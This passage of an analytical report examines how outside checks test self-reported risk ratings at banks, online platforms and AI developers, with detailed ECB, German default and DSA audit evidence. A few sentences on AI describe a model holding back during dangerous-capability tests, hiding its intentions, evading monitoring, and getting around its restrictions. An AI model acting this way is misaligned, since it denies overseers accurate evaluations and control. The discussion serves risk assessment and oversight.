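(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A company would therefore need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly probability is below one in 1,000. Very short records require the exact equation, under which three years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above 63%.

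Pooling companies' records gives more years of data but makes it less safe to assume that those years are independent. Ten AI developers with ten years each without an incident have a combined 100 company-years, which would put the upper bound on annual risk at 3%. If they use similar models and safeguards, however, the same flaw could cause incidents at all of them, so the 100 years are much weaker evidence of low risk.

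Counting test runs instead of years can still miss rare dangerous actions. If a model completes 3,000 independent runs without a dangerous action, the rate is probably below one in 1,000 runs, but the model could still take up to 1,000 dangerous actions over a million similar tasks. Real tasks may also differ from the tests. Checkers can also count more common warning signs, such as a model getting around its restrictions, but they then have to estimate how often a warning sign leads to a catastrophe, and there is no record to base that estimate on either.

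Banks face a milder version of this with their safest borrowers. If a bank gives each of 200 large companies a 0.1% annual chance of default and none defaults in five years, it has 1,000 borrower-years without a default. Assuming defaults are independent, that rules out an annual rate above about 0.3%, so the true rate could still be nearly three times the bank's estimate.

A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the rating was too low. If the yearly probability really were one in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe within three years would be only 0.3%. But this evidence would come too late for the rating to warn anyone.

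### Comparing several raters

Two ratings are comparable only if they cover the same risk at the same time and use the same definitions. Ratings from different banks often meet the first two conditions, because several banks lend to the same company. Platforms and AI developers rate only their own products, so an outsider has to produce the second rating.

When banks rate the same company, they often disagree. Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, compared the probabilities of default (PDs) that 40 German banks gave to 17,000 companies from 2008 to 2012, and found large differences for the same borrower. Only 5% of the variation came from some banks giving consistently higher or lower PDs than others. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026), in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that large US banks that share a loan also differ widely. The median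 gap between the highest and lowest PD was about 90% of the median PD, and wider gaps were not followed by more defaults.

If one bank puts a company's probability of default (PD) at 0.5% and another puts it at 1.1%, and both define PD the same way, at least one of them is wrong by 0.3 percentage points or more. The comparison doesn't show which, because the lower rater may be careless or may know the company better, and the true figure may be higher than both. Waiting to see whether the company defaults won't settle it, since either outcome is possible under both estimates. The banks would need to compare a large group of shared borrowers, and would then face the same problems of counting defaults.

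Both banks may also be right, because their estimates can measure different things. According to the Basel Committee's study, an outlier may use a different definition of default, and some banks estimate the risk over the coming year while others average it over the business cycle. Translating the banks' grades to a common scale can distort the comparison further. In the Committee's illustration, matching grades by their average probability of default moves some borrowers from a 2% grade to a 1% grade, although the borrowers themselves have not changed.

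*Some Evidence on the Consistency of Banks' Internal Credit Ratings* compared ratings from more than two dozen lenders in the 1990s. It treats occasional disagreement as normal, since reasonable people can differ about a borrower, and frequent or one-sided disagreement as a reason to review the ratings. That is a sensible approach. If supervisors instead treated the average rating as correct, banks would have a reason to copy each other, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the ratings were accurate.

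### Re-inspection by a supervisor

A supervisor can open the loan files, grade some of the borrowers again, and ask why the bank left certain years out of its data, none of which a statistical test can do. This comes closest to a re-rating with adequate evidence, but it needs legal access, skilled staff and time. Casellina and colleagues describe on-site inspections as thorough but slow and hard to scale up, and say that supervisors rarely publish the results.

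Inspectors can still be wrong. They depend on the bank's records, and they may check only whether the bank followed the rules for building a model. They may also lean towards caution, because the public blames supervisors much more for bank failures than for capital requirements that were slightly too high.

A regulator's choice of which companies to investigate can distort estimates of how many ratings are too low, even when every investigation is accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 ratings are too low. A regulator with time for ten investigations picks the companies with the most complaints and finds that six of their ratings are too low. The failure rate among the investigated ratings is 60%, compared with a true rate of 10%. Counting only proven failures among all 100 ratings gives 6%, because the regulator didn't investigate the other four low ratings.

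Enforcement under the DSA is similar. The Commission opened proceedings against X over illegal content and elections, against TikTok over elections, and against Temu, an online marketplace, over illegal products. It had reason to suspect each of them, so we can't tell from the results how often platforms under-rate their risks. Reviews that require a company's consent may be biased the other way, since companies with something to hide are less likely to agree.

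A regulator can avoid this by choosing some of its cases at random. If it checked 30 randomly chosen ratings and found none too low, the 3/n rule would put the share of ratings that are too low at no more than about 10%. Default data from banks come closer to a random sample because banks report on all their grades, whether or not a supervisor is suspicious. But Casellina and colleagues kept only banks that had reported every year from 2021 to 2024, so their results would leave out any bank that failed in that period.

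### Sampling the harm directly

A checker can test a platform's rating by sampling posts or products and counting how many are harmful, as the Commission did with mystery shoppers on Temu. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) recommends that audits combine such samples with legal analysis of the content. It distinguishes random samples, in which every item has an equal chance of selection, from convenience samples, which consist of whatever the researcher can easily get. Researchers often collect posts by hashtag, which misses people who discuss a subject without using the hashtag. The data that X supplied to researchers left out accounts it had banned, and X ended free access in 2023.

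When the checker takes the sample matters as much as the method. Posts sampled before moderation show what users upload, which is close to inherent risk, while posts sampled afterwards show what other users can see, which is closer to residual risk. Comparing the two would measure how well the safeguards work. If 20 of every 10,000 posts were illegal before moderation and 8 afterwards, moderation removed about 60% of the illegal posts. Only the platform can take the earlier sample, so an outsider has to trust it or supervise the sampling.

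Checking for rare harms takes a large sample. If one view in 10,000 shows illegal material, a random sample of 10,000 views has a 37% chance of containing none. The checker also has to decide what counts as illegal, and trained reviewers can disagree about that. Some harms, such as lost sleep, do not appear in individual posts.

Even a good measurement of how often a harm occurs may not show that a rating is too low, because most tiers are not tied to a frequency. A company could accept the measurement and keep its rating, unless its scale defines the tier by frequency, as X's did in 2023 for "almost certain".

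Tests of AI models also directly sample what a model does when someone asks it to do something dangerous. They can understate the danger if the testers prompt the model poorly or if the model holds back.

### Reviewing the company's argument

For AI catastrophes, there are no outcomes to count and few rival ratings, so judging whether a rating is too low depends largely on whether experts find the developer's argument convincing. Those experts need the full argument and the evidence behind it, and they need to be free to say that it fails.

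A reviewer's doubts about the argument for a rating don't automatically justify a higher one. Suppose an AI developer's argument for "low" risk has three steps: the list of threats is complete, the model cannot hide its intentions, and monitoring would catch a dangerous action. If the developer is 95% confident in each step and the steps are independent, it can be 86% confident in all three. A reviewer who agrees about the first two steps but is only 70% confident in monitoring would be 63% confident in all three. The rating then has less support, but the risk could still be low, because a model that monitoring fails to catch may have no harmful aims.

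Reviewers do better when they can produce a counterexample. If they get a dangerous action past the monitoring system, they have disproved a claim instead of just doubting it. But reviewers can miss what the developer missed, particularly if they come from the same field and share its assumptions. A reviewer who sees only a summary may not notice that a threat is missing from the list.

Anyone can check whether a company's public filings agree with one another. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) did this for Instagram in *From Reports to Reality*. The categories listed in Instagram's first DSA transparency report covered only 4.9 million of its 76.3 million content removals. Much of the gap may have been spam, which wasn't listed separately in that report and accounted for 29.6 million removals in the next one. A mismatch like this is a reason to question the figures behind a rating, but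 it doesn't show how much harm users encountered or which tier the risk belongs in.

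## Banks: internal models against supervisors' inspections and actual defaults

Banks' ratings have faced a much larger outside check than those of platforms or AI developers. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank inspected internal models at 65 large euro-area banks and expected the inspections to raise the risk-weighted assets calculated with those models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Under the capital formula, raising a loan's probability of default from 0.5% to about 0.65% would also increase its risk-weighted assets by about 12%.

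### How the ECB inspected the models

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covered 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks the ECB supervises directly. Inspectors carried out 200 investigations and examined nearly every approved model for market risk (losses on a bank's trading positions) and for counterparty credit risk (the chance that the other side of a derivatives contract defaults). There were too many credit models to examine them all, so the ECB picked those that covered the most lending and those whose performance already raised doubts. The chosen models covered 66% of the lending in scope.

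An investigation took about 30 weeks, including 14 at the bank, and the team had seven to nine people on average. The head of the team always worked for the ECB or a national supervisor. Inspectors ran the same tests at every bank, read the model's documentation and interviewed staff. An expert from a different authority then compared the draft report with others, so that similar flaws would lead to similar findings in different countries. The bank could dispute the facts before the ECB issued a decision.

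Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 flaws, or "findings", and put about 30% of them in the top two of four severity levels. Some were errors in basic arithmetic. A bank should calculate a default rate for each year and then average the yearly rates, but several banks divided all their defaults by all their borrowers. In the ECB's example, a growing bank has 500 borrowers and 25 defaults in its first year (5%), and 2,400 borrowers and 55 defaults in its seventh (2.3%). Averaging the seven yearly rates gives 3.1%. Pooling the borrowers gives 2.7%, because the later years had more borrowers and lower default rates. A check against the latest defaults would have missed this error, since 2.7% is above 2.3%, but inspectors found it because they could see the calculation.

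The ECB used two kinds of binding correction. An obligation required the bank to fix a flaw by a deadline, often 12 to 18 months away. A limitation took effect at once and stayed until the ECB confirmed that the bank had fixed the flaw. It could multiply the bank's estimates, for example, or set a minimum for them. Of the 253 decisions the ECB had issued or was preparing, 74% contained at least one limitation. Most of the multipliers on probabilities of default were between 1.1 and 1.2, but about one in ten was above 1.5.

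The increase in RWA reduced banks' common equity ratios, which measure their highest-quality capital as a percentage of RWA. The ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points, and the median fall was 0.51 points. Investigations raised the RWA they covered by an average of 26%, but the median increase was 10%, so a minority of models needed much larger increases than the rest.

### Which models had the most serious problems

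| Type of model | Investigations | Increase in RWA | Investigations with a severe finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to larger companies and banks, and specialised lending | 76 | €188 billion | 96% (PD or loss given default) |
| Loans to households and smaller companies | 85 | €65 billion | 67% (PD); 95% (loss given default) |
| Market risk | 31 | €11 billion | About 60% (main loss model) |
| Counterparty credit risk | 8 | €11 billion | 60% (validation and governance) |
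| Total | 200 | €275 billion | |

Models for larger borrowers produced two-thirds of the increase, although they accounted for fewer investigations than models for households and smaller companies. Large companies and banks rarely default, so a lender has few cases of its own and has to rely on outside data. Some banks could not find representative loss data and estimated loss given default (LGD) without it.

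PDs for households and smaller companies did better. More than 70% of those investigations found no severe flaw in how the bank calculated its yearly and long-run default rates. Inspectors more often criticised models for not separating risky borrowers from safe ones well enough.

The increase for market risk was only €11 billion, partly because the ECB's corrections went in both directions. Capital for trading depends on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a bank's trading positions should exceed only 1% of the time, and supervisors multiply it by at least three. The ECB recalculated this multiplier for 30 banks using a single method, and it rose for half of them and fell for eight. Despite the small increase, just over 80% of the banks that modelled the risk of default and downgrade in their trading positions received a severe finding on that model.

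### How much of the increase was under-rating

An ECB press release (2021) presented the result as showing that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described it as under-reporting. The project report is more cautious and supports a weaker claim.

Some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the same rules differently, or had given banks little guidance, before the ECB applied a single interpretation. A bank could therefore receive a finding even though it had followed its previous supervisor's interpretation. Its capital requirement may still have been too low for its risk, but the change in interpretation doesn't show that it was.

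Other increases resulted from a lack of evidence. When inspectors doubted a bank's LGD estimates for large borrowers but couldn't measure the error, the ECB often set a floor at the regulators' standard value, which was 45% for ordinary unsecured loans. About 36% of the decisions on these models used such a floor. In these cases, the bank's own estimate was unsupported but may have been right. Requiring the higher figure until the bank can justify a lower one is sensible supervision, but the resulting increase in RWA reflects caution as well as error.

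The method was also more likely to raise RWA than to lower them. For credit risk, the ECB imposes limitations to guard against estimates that are too low, while a bank with an overcautious model has to apply to change it. However, the total includes changes that banks requested themselves, which could raise or lower RWA, because the ECB combined 81 of the 200 investigations with such requests.

The ECB's figure may also be too low. It leaves out the effect of repairs that banks had yet to make, and it misses banks that improved a model before the inspectors came or gave it up for a simpler approach. The ECB chose which credit models to inspect partly because it suspected problems, so the 12% shouldn't be applied to the third of lending that it didn't inspect.

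The project report does not divide the €275 billion into corrected errors and added caution, so the total does not measure how much risk banks had hidden. The ECB's examples and the large multipliers at some banks do show that banks underrated some risks.

### Reported PDs against defaults in Germany

Comparing banks' estimates with actual defaults avoids the question of how to interpret the rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's register of large loans to compare the PDs that banks reported with what happened to the borrowers. From 2007, German banks could apply to use internal models to set capital, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data did so. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time over several years, as supervisors approved each model. During that period, each bank estimated PDs both for loans it had moved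 and for loans it had not, but only the PDs for the moved loans affected its capital requirement.

| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | PD affects capital | PD doesn't yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) on loans where the PD affected capital than on their other loans, yet more of those borrowers defaulted. Defaults on these loans exceeded the PDs in all five years, including the recovery, and not only in 2008 and 2009, when a recession could explain the gap. The same banks' other loans showed no such gap overall.

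The two sets of loans might still have gone to different kinds of company. So Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, when one loan was already under the new system and the other was not yet. The same company's estimated PD was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it affected the capital requirement. Correcting a gap of that size at the median PD of 0.38% would raise the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

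The gap was largest for the loans that banks rated safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Behn and colleagues estimated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these banks' loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%, with €24.4 billion of it from the quarter with the lowest PDs. Sorting loans by reported PD exaggerates the pattern, because the lowest group will include borrowers whose risk a model underestimated by chance. But if chance were the whole explanation, the group with the highest PDs should have defaulted less often than reported, and it defaulted about 1.2 times as often as reported.

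Interest rates are the main evidence that the banks knew about the extra risk. Banks charged more on loans whose PDs understated later defaults, even when lending to the same company in the same year, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed their own PDs. Final losses were also 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on the portfolios under the new system.

The evidence from interest rates is weaker than the evidence from defaults. The register doesn't record rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only about 4% of the observations. A bank may also charge a higher rate because it expects to recover less after a default, or because the borrower has few other lenders. Bank staff could change a rate whenever they learned something new, while supervisors might question a model if staff overrode its results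 too often. Interest rates could therefore predict defaults better than PDs even if no one was concealing anything.

Evidence from Behn and colleagues counts against rigid rules as the cause. They compared loans for which banks estimated only the probability of default (PD) with loans for which banks also estimated loss given default (LGD) and other inputs. If rigid rules were the cause, banks should have done better where they had more discretion, but risk weights were lower and losses were higher on those loans. The evidence from PDs alone is mixed, because from 2010 to 2012 they underestimated defaults by more where banks estimated only the PD.

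The PDs on existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new system, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered their old ratings. The shortfall was larger on loans made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009. This could happen innocently. If several banks assess a company with models that are right on average, and the most optimistic bank wins the loan by offering the best terms, the register records only the most optimistic PD. The PDs were too low under either explanation, but Behn and colleagues, who do not allege fraud, think it more likely that banks used their discretion to save capital, partly because banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company.

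The same study gives good evidence for internal models. Models that supervisors had approved were better than those still awaiting approval at separating companies that later defaulted from those that didn't. The banks' ratings therefore ranked borrowers usefully but understated the level of risk. A supervisor can correct the level with a multiplier, as the ECB often did, though this wouldn't fix a bad ranking.

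Newer figures are more reassuring about the level of banks' PDs. At the end of 2024, average PDs were above average default rates over the previous ten years in every loan class the EBA compared. This test is looser than the German one because it uses averages for whole classes, so cautious banks can offset others whose PDs are too low. PDs that allow for bad years should also exceed the default rate of a fairly calm decade.

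The EBA now also collects the PDs that banks estimate for their accounts, which gives a second figure from the same bank for the same kind of loan. Accounting PDs are usually lower than regulatory ones, partly because regulatory PDs include a margin of caution. In about a quarter of cases the accounting PD is higher, and for some corporate portfolios it is at least 75% higher. Accounting estimates respond more to current conditions, so a higher accounting PD doesn't prove under-rating. But a supervisor can ask a bank why it expects more defaults in its accounts than in its capital calculation, without having to infer interest rates.

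### Giving many banks the same portfolio

If every bank rates the same assets, differences in risk can't explain why the results differ. Each year the European Banking Authority (EBA) gives banks hypothetical trades and asks them to calculate the risk. The latest exercise covered 43 banks in 13 countries, and the EBA (2026) reports that the spread in their value-at-risk (VaR) estimates remained low by historical standards. The spread was wider for stressed VaR, which repeats the calculation with data from a crisis, and for the risk of default and downgrade. Supervisors considered most of the deviations justified.

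Some of the improvement over the years comes from practice. Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2025), Hungary's central bank, reported that the spread had probably fallen because banks submitted better data, had clearer instructions and knew the test portfolios. None of these changes makes a bank's model more accurate for its own trades.

In 2013, the Basel Committee compared how 32 banks rated the same large companies, banks and governments as borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. The Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their assets. An early EBA study was less favourable, finding that regulation and the structure of banks' balance sheets explained only half of the variation in risk-weighted assets (RWA), according to GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half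 of all RWA variation, says EBA*.

The EBA's newest credit exercise compares banks' actual loans, so it has to separate differences in risk from differences in method. Across 40 banks, the range containing nearly all of the average probabilities of default for corporate loans narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of the banks stayed about as far apart, so the narrowing came from outliers moving closer to the rest. Loss given default showed no clear trend.

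The EBA sorted banks by their default rates over ten years to see whether risk explained the remaining differences. Banks with higher default rates reported higher PDs on average, but the groups' PDs overlapped widely, and for corporate loans the two groups with the lowest default rates were hard to tell apart. The EBA concluded that differences in risk alone did not seem to justify the spread.

### How much variation is legitimate

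Banks can defend much of the remaining variation. Recoveries after a default depend on a country's insolvency law and courts, so a bank in a country with slow courts should report a higher LGD. Regulators also allow different methods. In an ECB example, a borrower defaults on a loan of 100 and repays 35 over the next four years. The LGD is 69.5% if the bank discounts the repayments at 5.5% a year and 66.7% if it discounts them at about 2%, so two banks could report different LGDs without either misjudging the borrower. The EBA had specified the discount rate, but its guidelines weren't yet binding, so the ECB could only recommend that banks take account of them.

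Some of the variation that the statistics leave unexplained is therefore justified. The EBA found that the amount of collateral explained only 15% of the variation in banks' LGDs for corporate loans, but it used a single average per bank, which captures little about the quality of the collateral or how easily the bank could sell it. Better data might explain more, so the unexplained share is closer to an upper limit on unjustified variation than to an estimate of it.

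Supervisors compared estimates from 87 banks with the benchmarks and, on average, considered almost half of them adequate. In several portfolios, they found that about 10% to 13% of estimates were too low without justification, while rarely more than 5% were too high without justification. Honest disagreement should produce about as many high estimates as low ones, so the difference suggests that some of the variation comes from banks' interest in lower capital requirements. This fits the German results, although supervisors may look harder for low estimates, which could account for part of the difference.

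When the ECB simulated the effect of its limitations, banks' LGDs for unsecured loans to large companies and financial institutions became much more alike, largely because the floors moved many of them to the same 45%. This makes banks easier to compare, whether or not 45% is accurate.

### Repairs since the review

Regulators expected banks to bring most of their models into line with the EBA's new rules by January 2022. In September 2025, a number of banks were still using models that only partly complied, and supervisors expected some repairs to finish only in 2026. Some of these banks had already rebuilt a model and passed an inspection but were waiting for permission to use it. A late repair need not leave a bank short of capital, because the ECB's limitations on a model stay in force until it confirms that the bank has fixed the flaw.

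The comparisons between banks seem to have added little to the inspections. In about half of their answers, supervisors said they had not used the latest results to identify new underestimates, often because they were already dealing with the problem.

In July 2025, the ECB revised its guide to internal models, which explains how it interprets the rules, and added expectations for models that use machine learning (ECB, 2025). The new version also clarifies that a bank's senior managers are responsible for making sure an application is ready before submission (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB revises guide to internal models*, 2025). In June 2026, the ECB removed the guide's material on how much of an unused credit line borrowers draw before they default, pending EBA guidelines (Management Solutions, *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*). The guide sets out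 what inspectors expect, so the supervisors' answers to the EBA are better evidence of how models were performing in 2025.

Banks are also rating less of their lending themselves. By June 2025, internal models covered just under half of performing exposures at EU banks, though the share was 57.6% at the largest ones. New Basel rules have moved many corporate loans to a version of the internal-model approach in which regulators set the loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan lost if the borrower defaults. In models for households and smaller companies, LGD was the input in which inspectors had most often found severe flaws.

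## Platforms: self-ratings against audits and regulators' tests

The ECB's inspectors could examine a bank's model and impose a multiplier on its estimates, but a DSA auditor can't change a platform's risk rating from medium to high. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company met each of its obligations and recommends improvements where it did not. The nearest equivalents to the ECB's review are the European Commission's cases against two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, in which the Commission compared the companies' risk assessments with evidence about the products on sale.

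### What the auditors check

The Commission's rules for DSA audits require auditors to analyse whether a company "diligently identified, analysed, and assessed" its systemic risks, and whether its safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective. An auditor could read this as an instruction to check the ratings, but in the first round of reports, published at the end of 2024, auditors mostly checked the procedure, according to Holznagel in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. For YouTube, the accounting firm EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds, and the reasons given for each risk's probability and severity. The wording of its report suggests that it did not score any risks itself. Holznagel concedes that the detailed provisions of the audit rules steer auditors towards examining how a company reached its conclusions, but argues that the Act requires them to assess compliance,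 which includes whether the company found the right risks.

Auditors also tended to accept the company's own reading of the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and its report on Facebook copied the text of the Act as the audit standard, sometimes adding Meta's definitions. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Meta defined "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case where EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate. An auditor who treats risk ratings the same way can confirm that a "medium" rating follows from the company's scale without asking whether the scale makes sense.

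Auditors did little testing of their own. For example, EY submitted or inspected a notice in Facebook's reporting tool and confirmed that the sender got a receipt. By contrast, Holznagel writes, evaluators under an earlier German law on online hate speech sent a platform a large number of notices and recorded what it did. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. Article 34 requires companies to consider how their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, affect every systemic risk, so these audits left out a large part of what a rating is supposed to measure.

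### The verdicts on risk assessment

Four first-round audits show how differently auditors treated the duty to assess risk.

| Service | Auditor | Outcome for the Article 34 risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Complied in all material respects; EY recommended better records of the scoring |
| Facebook | EY | No opinion, because the Commission was investigating |
| TikTok | KPMG | No opinion, for the same reason |
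| X | FTI Consulting | Shortcomings found, although the Commission was investigating |

EY also gave no opinion on Facebook's safeguards under Article 35, and KPMG gave none on TikTok's. EY's results for YouTube and Facebook differed because of where the Commission had opened investigations, so the difference doesn't show which company had assessed its risks better. Auditors therefore did the least checking on the services that the Commission most suspected of under-rating their risks.

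X was the exception. FTI wrote that it had seen no evidence that X carried out its risk assessments in a "robust and effective way". If this criticism of X's procedure is right, its ratings were unsupported, but not necessarily too low. X has since replaced FTI as its auditor. Holznagel considered FTI's audit the most ambitious of the round, but added that FTI may have found more problems partly because X was less compliant.

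The overall opinions, by contrast, are nearly all negative. KPMG counted the second-round opinions, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* compared them with those from the first round.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall result | At least one negative verdict for every service except Wikipedia | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments (Snapchat), 1 positive (Stripchat), 2 with no opinion (Facebook and Instagram) |
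| Verdicts on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

One negative verdict is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a company did. If an audit covered 40 obligations and each had an independent 11% chance of a negative verdict, the chance of at least one would be 99%. Cutting the 11% to 6% would lower that chance only to about 92% (1 − 0.94^40). A platform could therefore improve a great deal on individual obligations and still very likely get a negative overall opinion.

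Most of the problems were outside risk assessment. According to KPMG, platforms struggled most often with the clarity of their terms and conditions, the tools for reporting illegal content, and their transparency reports. Obligations on content moderation received the most negative opinions. The shares in each round add up to 100%, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. The rise from 72% to 79% is not evidence that risk assessments improved, because auditors gave no opinion on many of those the Commission was investigating.

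Temu and the pornography site XNXX should have had second-round audits, but neither had published a report by December 2025. Temu's risk assessment is the one the Commission later found most clearly too optimistic.

### The 2026 round

Reports from the third round started coming out in November 2026. Scott and Jahangir found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument.

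FTI did more here than check procedure. It considered Pornhub's argument and disagreed with the conclusion. But they disagreed about the safeguard, and Pornhub could be right that some users would move elsewhere while still doing too little for the minors who stay. The Act lets a company reject an auditor's recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative. Pornhub kept its policy after two adverse verdicts, and only the Commission can force it to change.

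The new audits cover more than the earlier ones. Compact expected them to draw on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which ask a platform to carry out a risk review and rate its overall risk to minors as low, medium or high. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a risk level to check on a scale set by the Commission. Most companies compared their child protection work with the guidelines in their 2026 reports. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them, and Snapchat added two risks, access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime.

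Additions like these change which risks a company rates, and an omission can understate risk as much as a low score can. Google added the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged in its 2026 report that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. At the time, the Commission was investigating whether X's Grok chatbot had generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. But Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly treated the risk as coming from images made elsewhere. A rating based on that definition could be accurate and still miss any images Grok generates.

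### How much the audits agree

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties: being transparent about recommender systems, not targeting ads by profiling minors, and not targeting ads with sensitive personal data. Auditors approached the same legal requirement in different ways and with different technical depth, and reached inconsistent results. The study did not cover Articles 34 and 35, but auditors probably differ at least as much there, because "systemic risk" is harder to interpret than a ban on a type of advertisement.

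The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. It gives them five main techniques: inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning staff, confirming information with third parties, and repeating a procedure. These techniques suit a ledger or an approval process, where a control that works on the day of the audit will probably work the next day. Solarova and colleagues argue that they suit a recommender system badly, because its output depends on who is using it and changes all the time.

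They also point to a problem with relying on what a platform reports about itself. In earlier research they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never posted a comment. An auditor who read only the documents describing the feature could easily have missed this, while one with a few test accounts would have found it.

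Solarova and colleagues propose running such accounts systematically, by simulating users, recording what the algorithm shows them and analysing the results. This would bring audits much closer to measuring harm. It would not settle a rating on its own, because small choices about the test accounts, such as session length, can change the result. The Act also sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. The researchers warn that a rigid standard could fit some platforms badly, and there is a trade-off between making audits comparable and suiting them to each service.

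An inaccurate count of removed posts can also undermine a rating, because platforms use such counts to estimate how likely a harm is. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) reviewed what all 19 first-round audits found about transparency duties and reported significant discrepancies in how platforms carried them out. Zornetta concludes that making disclosure compulsory hasn't made it reliable. Financial auditors work with standards developed over decades, but platforms still use different formats and measures, so they are hard to check against one another. KPMG's count shows that transparency reporting was still a common weakness a year later. These findings don't establish whether a particular rating is too high or too low, since a platform may understate the risk if it undercounts removals or overstate it if it counts the same post twice.

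### Whether any rating has risen

Comparing one risk across platforms and years is hard because each platform divides and scores risks in its own way, and X has changed its definitions. The table lists the changes in published ratings that are relevant to whether outside checks led platforms to raise any of them.

| Platform and risk | Published residual rating | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| X, illegal hate speech | Fell in 2024; medium in 2025 | Commission proceedings since December 2023; critical audit by FTI in 2024 |
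| X, child sexual abuse material | Fell in 2024; low in 2025 | As above |
| X, consumer protection | Rose slightly in 2024, when X merged the sale of illegal goods into it | As above |
| TikTok, fundamental rights | Medium in 2025 | No opinion from KPMG in the first round |
| Snapchat, illegal content in the UK | Revised after the regulator objected | Ofcom's review of the assessment, 2025–26 |

X lowered its residual ratings in five areas in the first assessment after the Commission opened proceedings against it. The one clear rise came when X rearranged its categories, so outside checks may not have caused it. In 2025, X rated elections medium, although the rating should have been low under its own published matrix. X may have been more cautious because the Commission was investigating it over elections, or it may have made a mistake.

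The closest any regulator has come to directly disputing a tier was in the UK, under a different law. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk that their users will encounter illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, describes its review of Snap's risk assessment for Snapchat in *Snap Inc's compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026). Snap did not appear to have given a risk level to every kind of priority illegal content, and Ofcom was concerned about the levels Snap had given. Ofcom also found Snap's revised assessment inadequate. Snap then gave assurances about what it would do, and Ofcom opened and closed a formal case on the same day, 15 January 2026.

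Ofcom could challenge companies' ratings because it expected a risk level for each kind of content. Article 34 of the DSA sets no scale and requires no level, so the Commission can fault an assessment as careless or incomplete, but companies don't have to give a rating that it could reject. That helps explain why clear examples of a rating rising under regulatory pressure are scarce in the EU, although some companies may also have quietly changed a score while changing their method.

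### Evidence the companies had and left out

Several platforms could have backed their ratings with better data than they published. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) compares Snap's and YouTube's 2025 EU assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits, as Chapman and Steinberg had done for Meta and TikTok. It found that Snap and YouTube both had detailed internal data on how people use their products and could measure whether a safeguard worked. But their EU assessments largely described policies, features and processes, and left out the measurements readers would need to judge the safeguards.

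The companies measured user behaviour for their own purposes, which weakens the possible defence that harms such as compulsive use are too vague to measure. They could therefore have included numbers with a "medium" rating in a public report, though the comparison can't show whether those numbers would have supported the rating.

*From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, two civil-society groups that work on rights and democracy, compared the first and second rounds of platforms' reports on elections and civic debate. It found that platforms also described consulting stakeholders without linking this input to any change in their severity ratings. Readers therefore can't tell whether the consultations confirmed the platforms' views or were ignored. ECNL found TikTok's 2025 report similarly hard to use because it concentrates on safeguards and has no separate section on fundamental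 rights, the area that TikTok rated medium risk.

### Temu's assessment

Temu is a Chinese-owned marketplace that became a very large platform under the DSA on 31 May 2024. BEUC, which represents 45 consumer groups in 31 countries, had filed complaints about it earlier that month. The Commission asked Temu for information in June and October and opened formal proceedings on 31 October 2024, partly over how Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products on its service.

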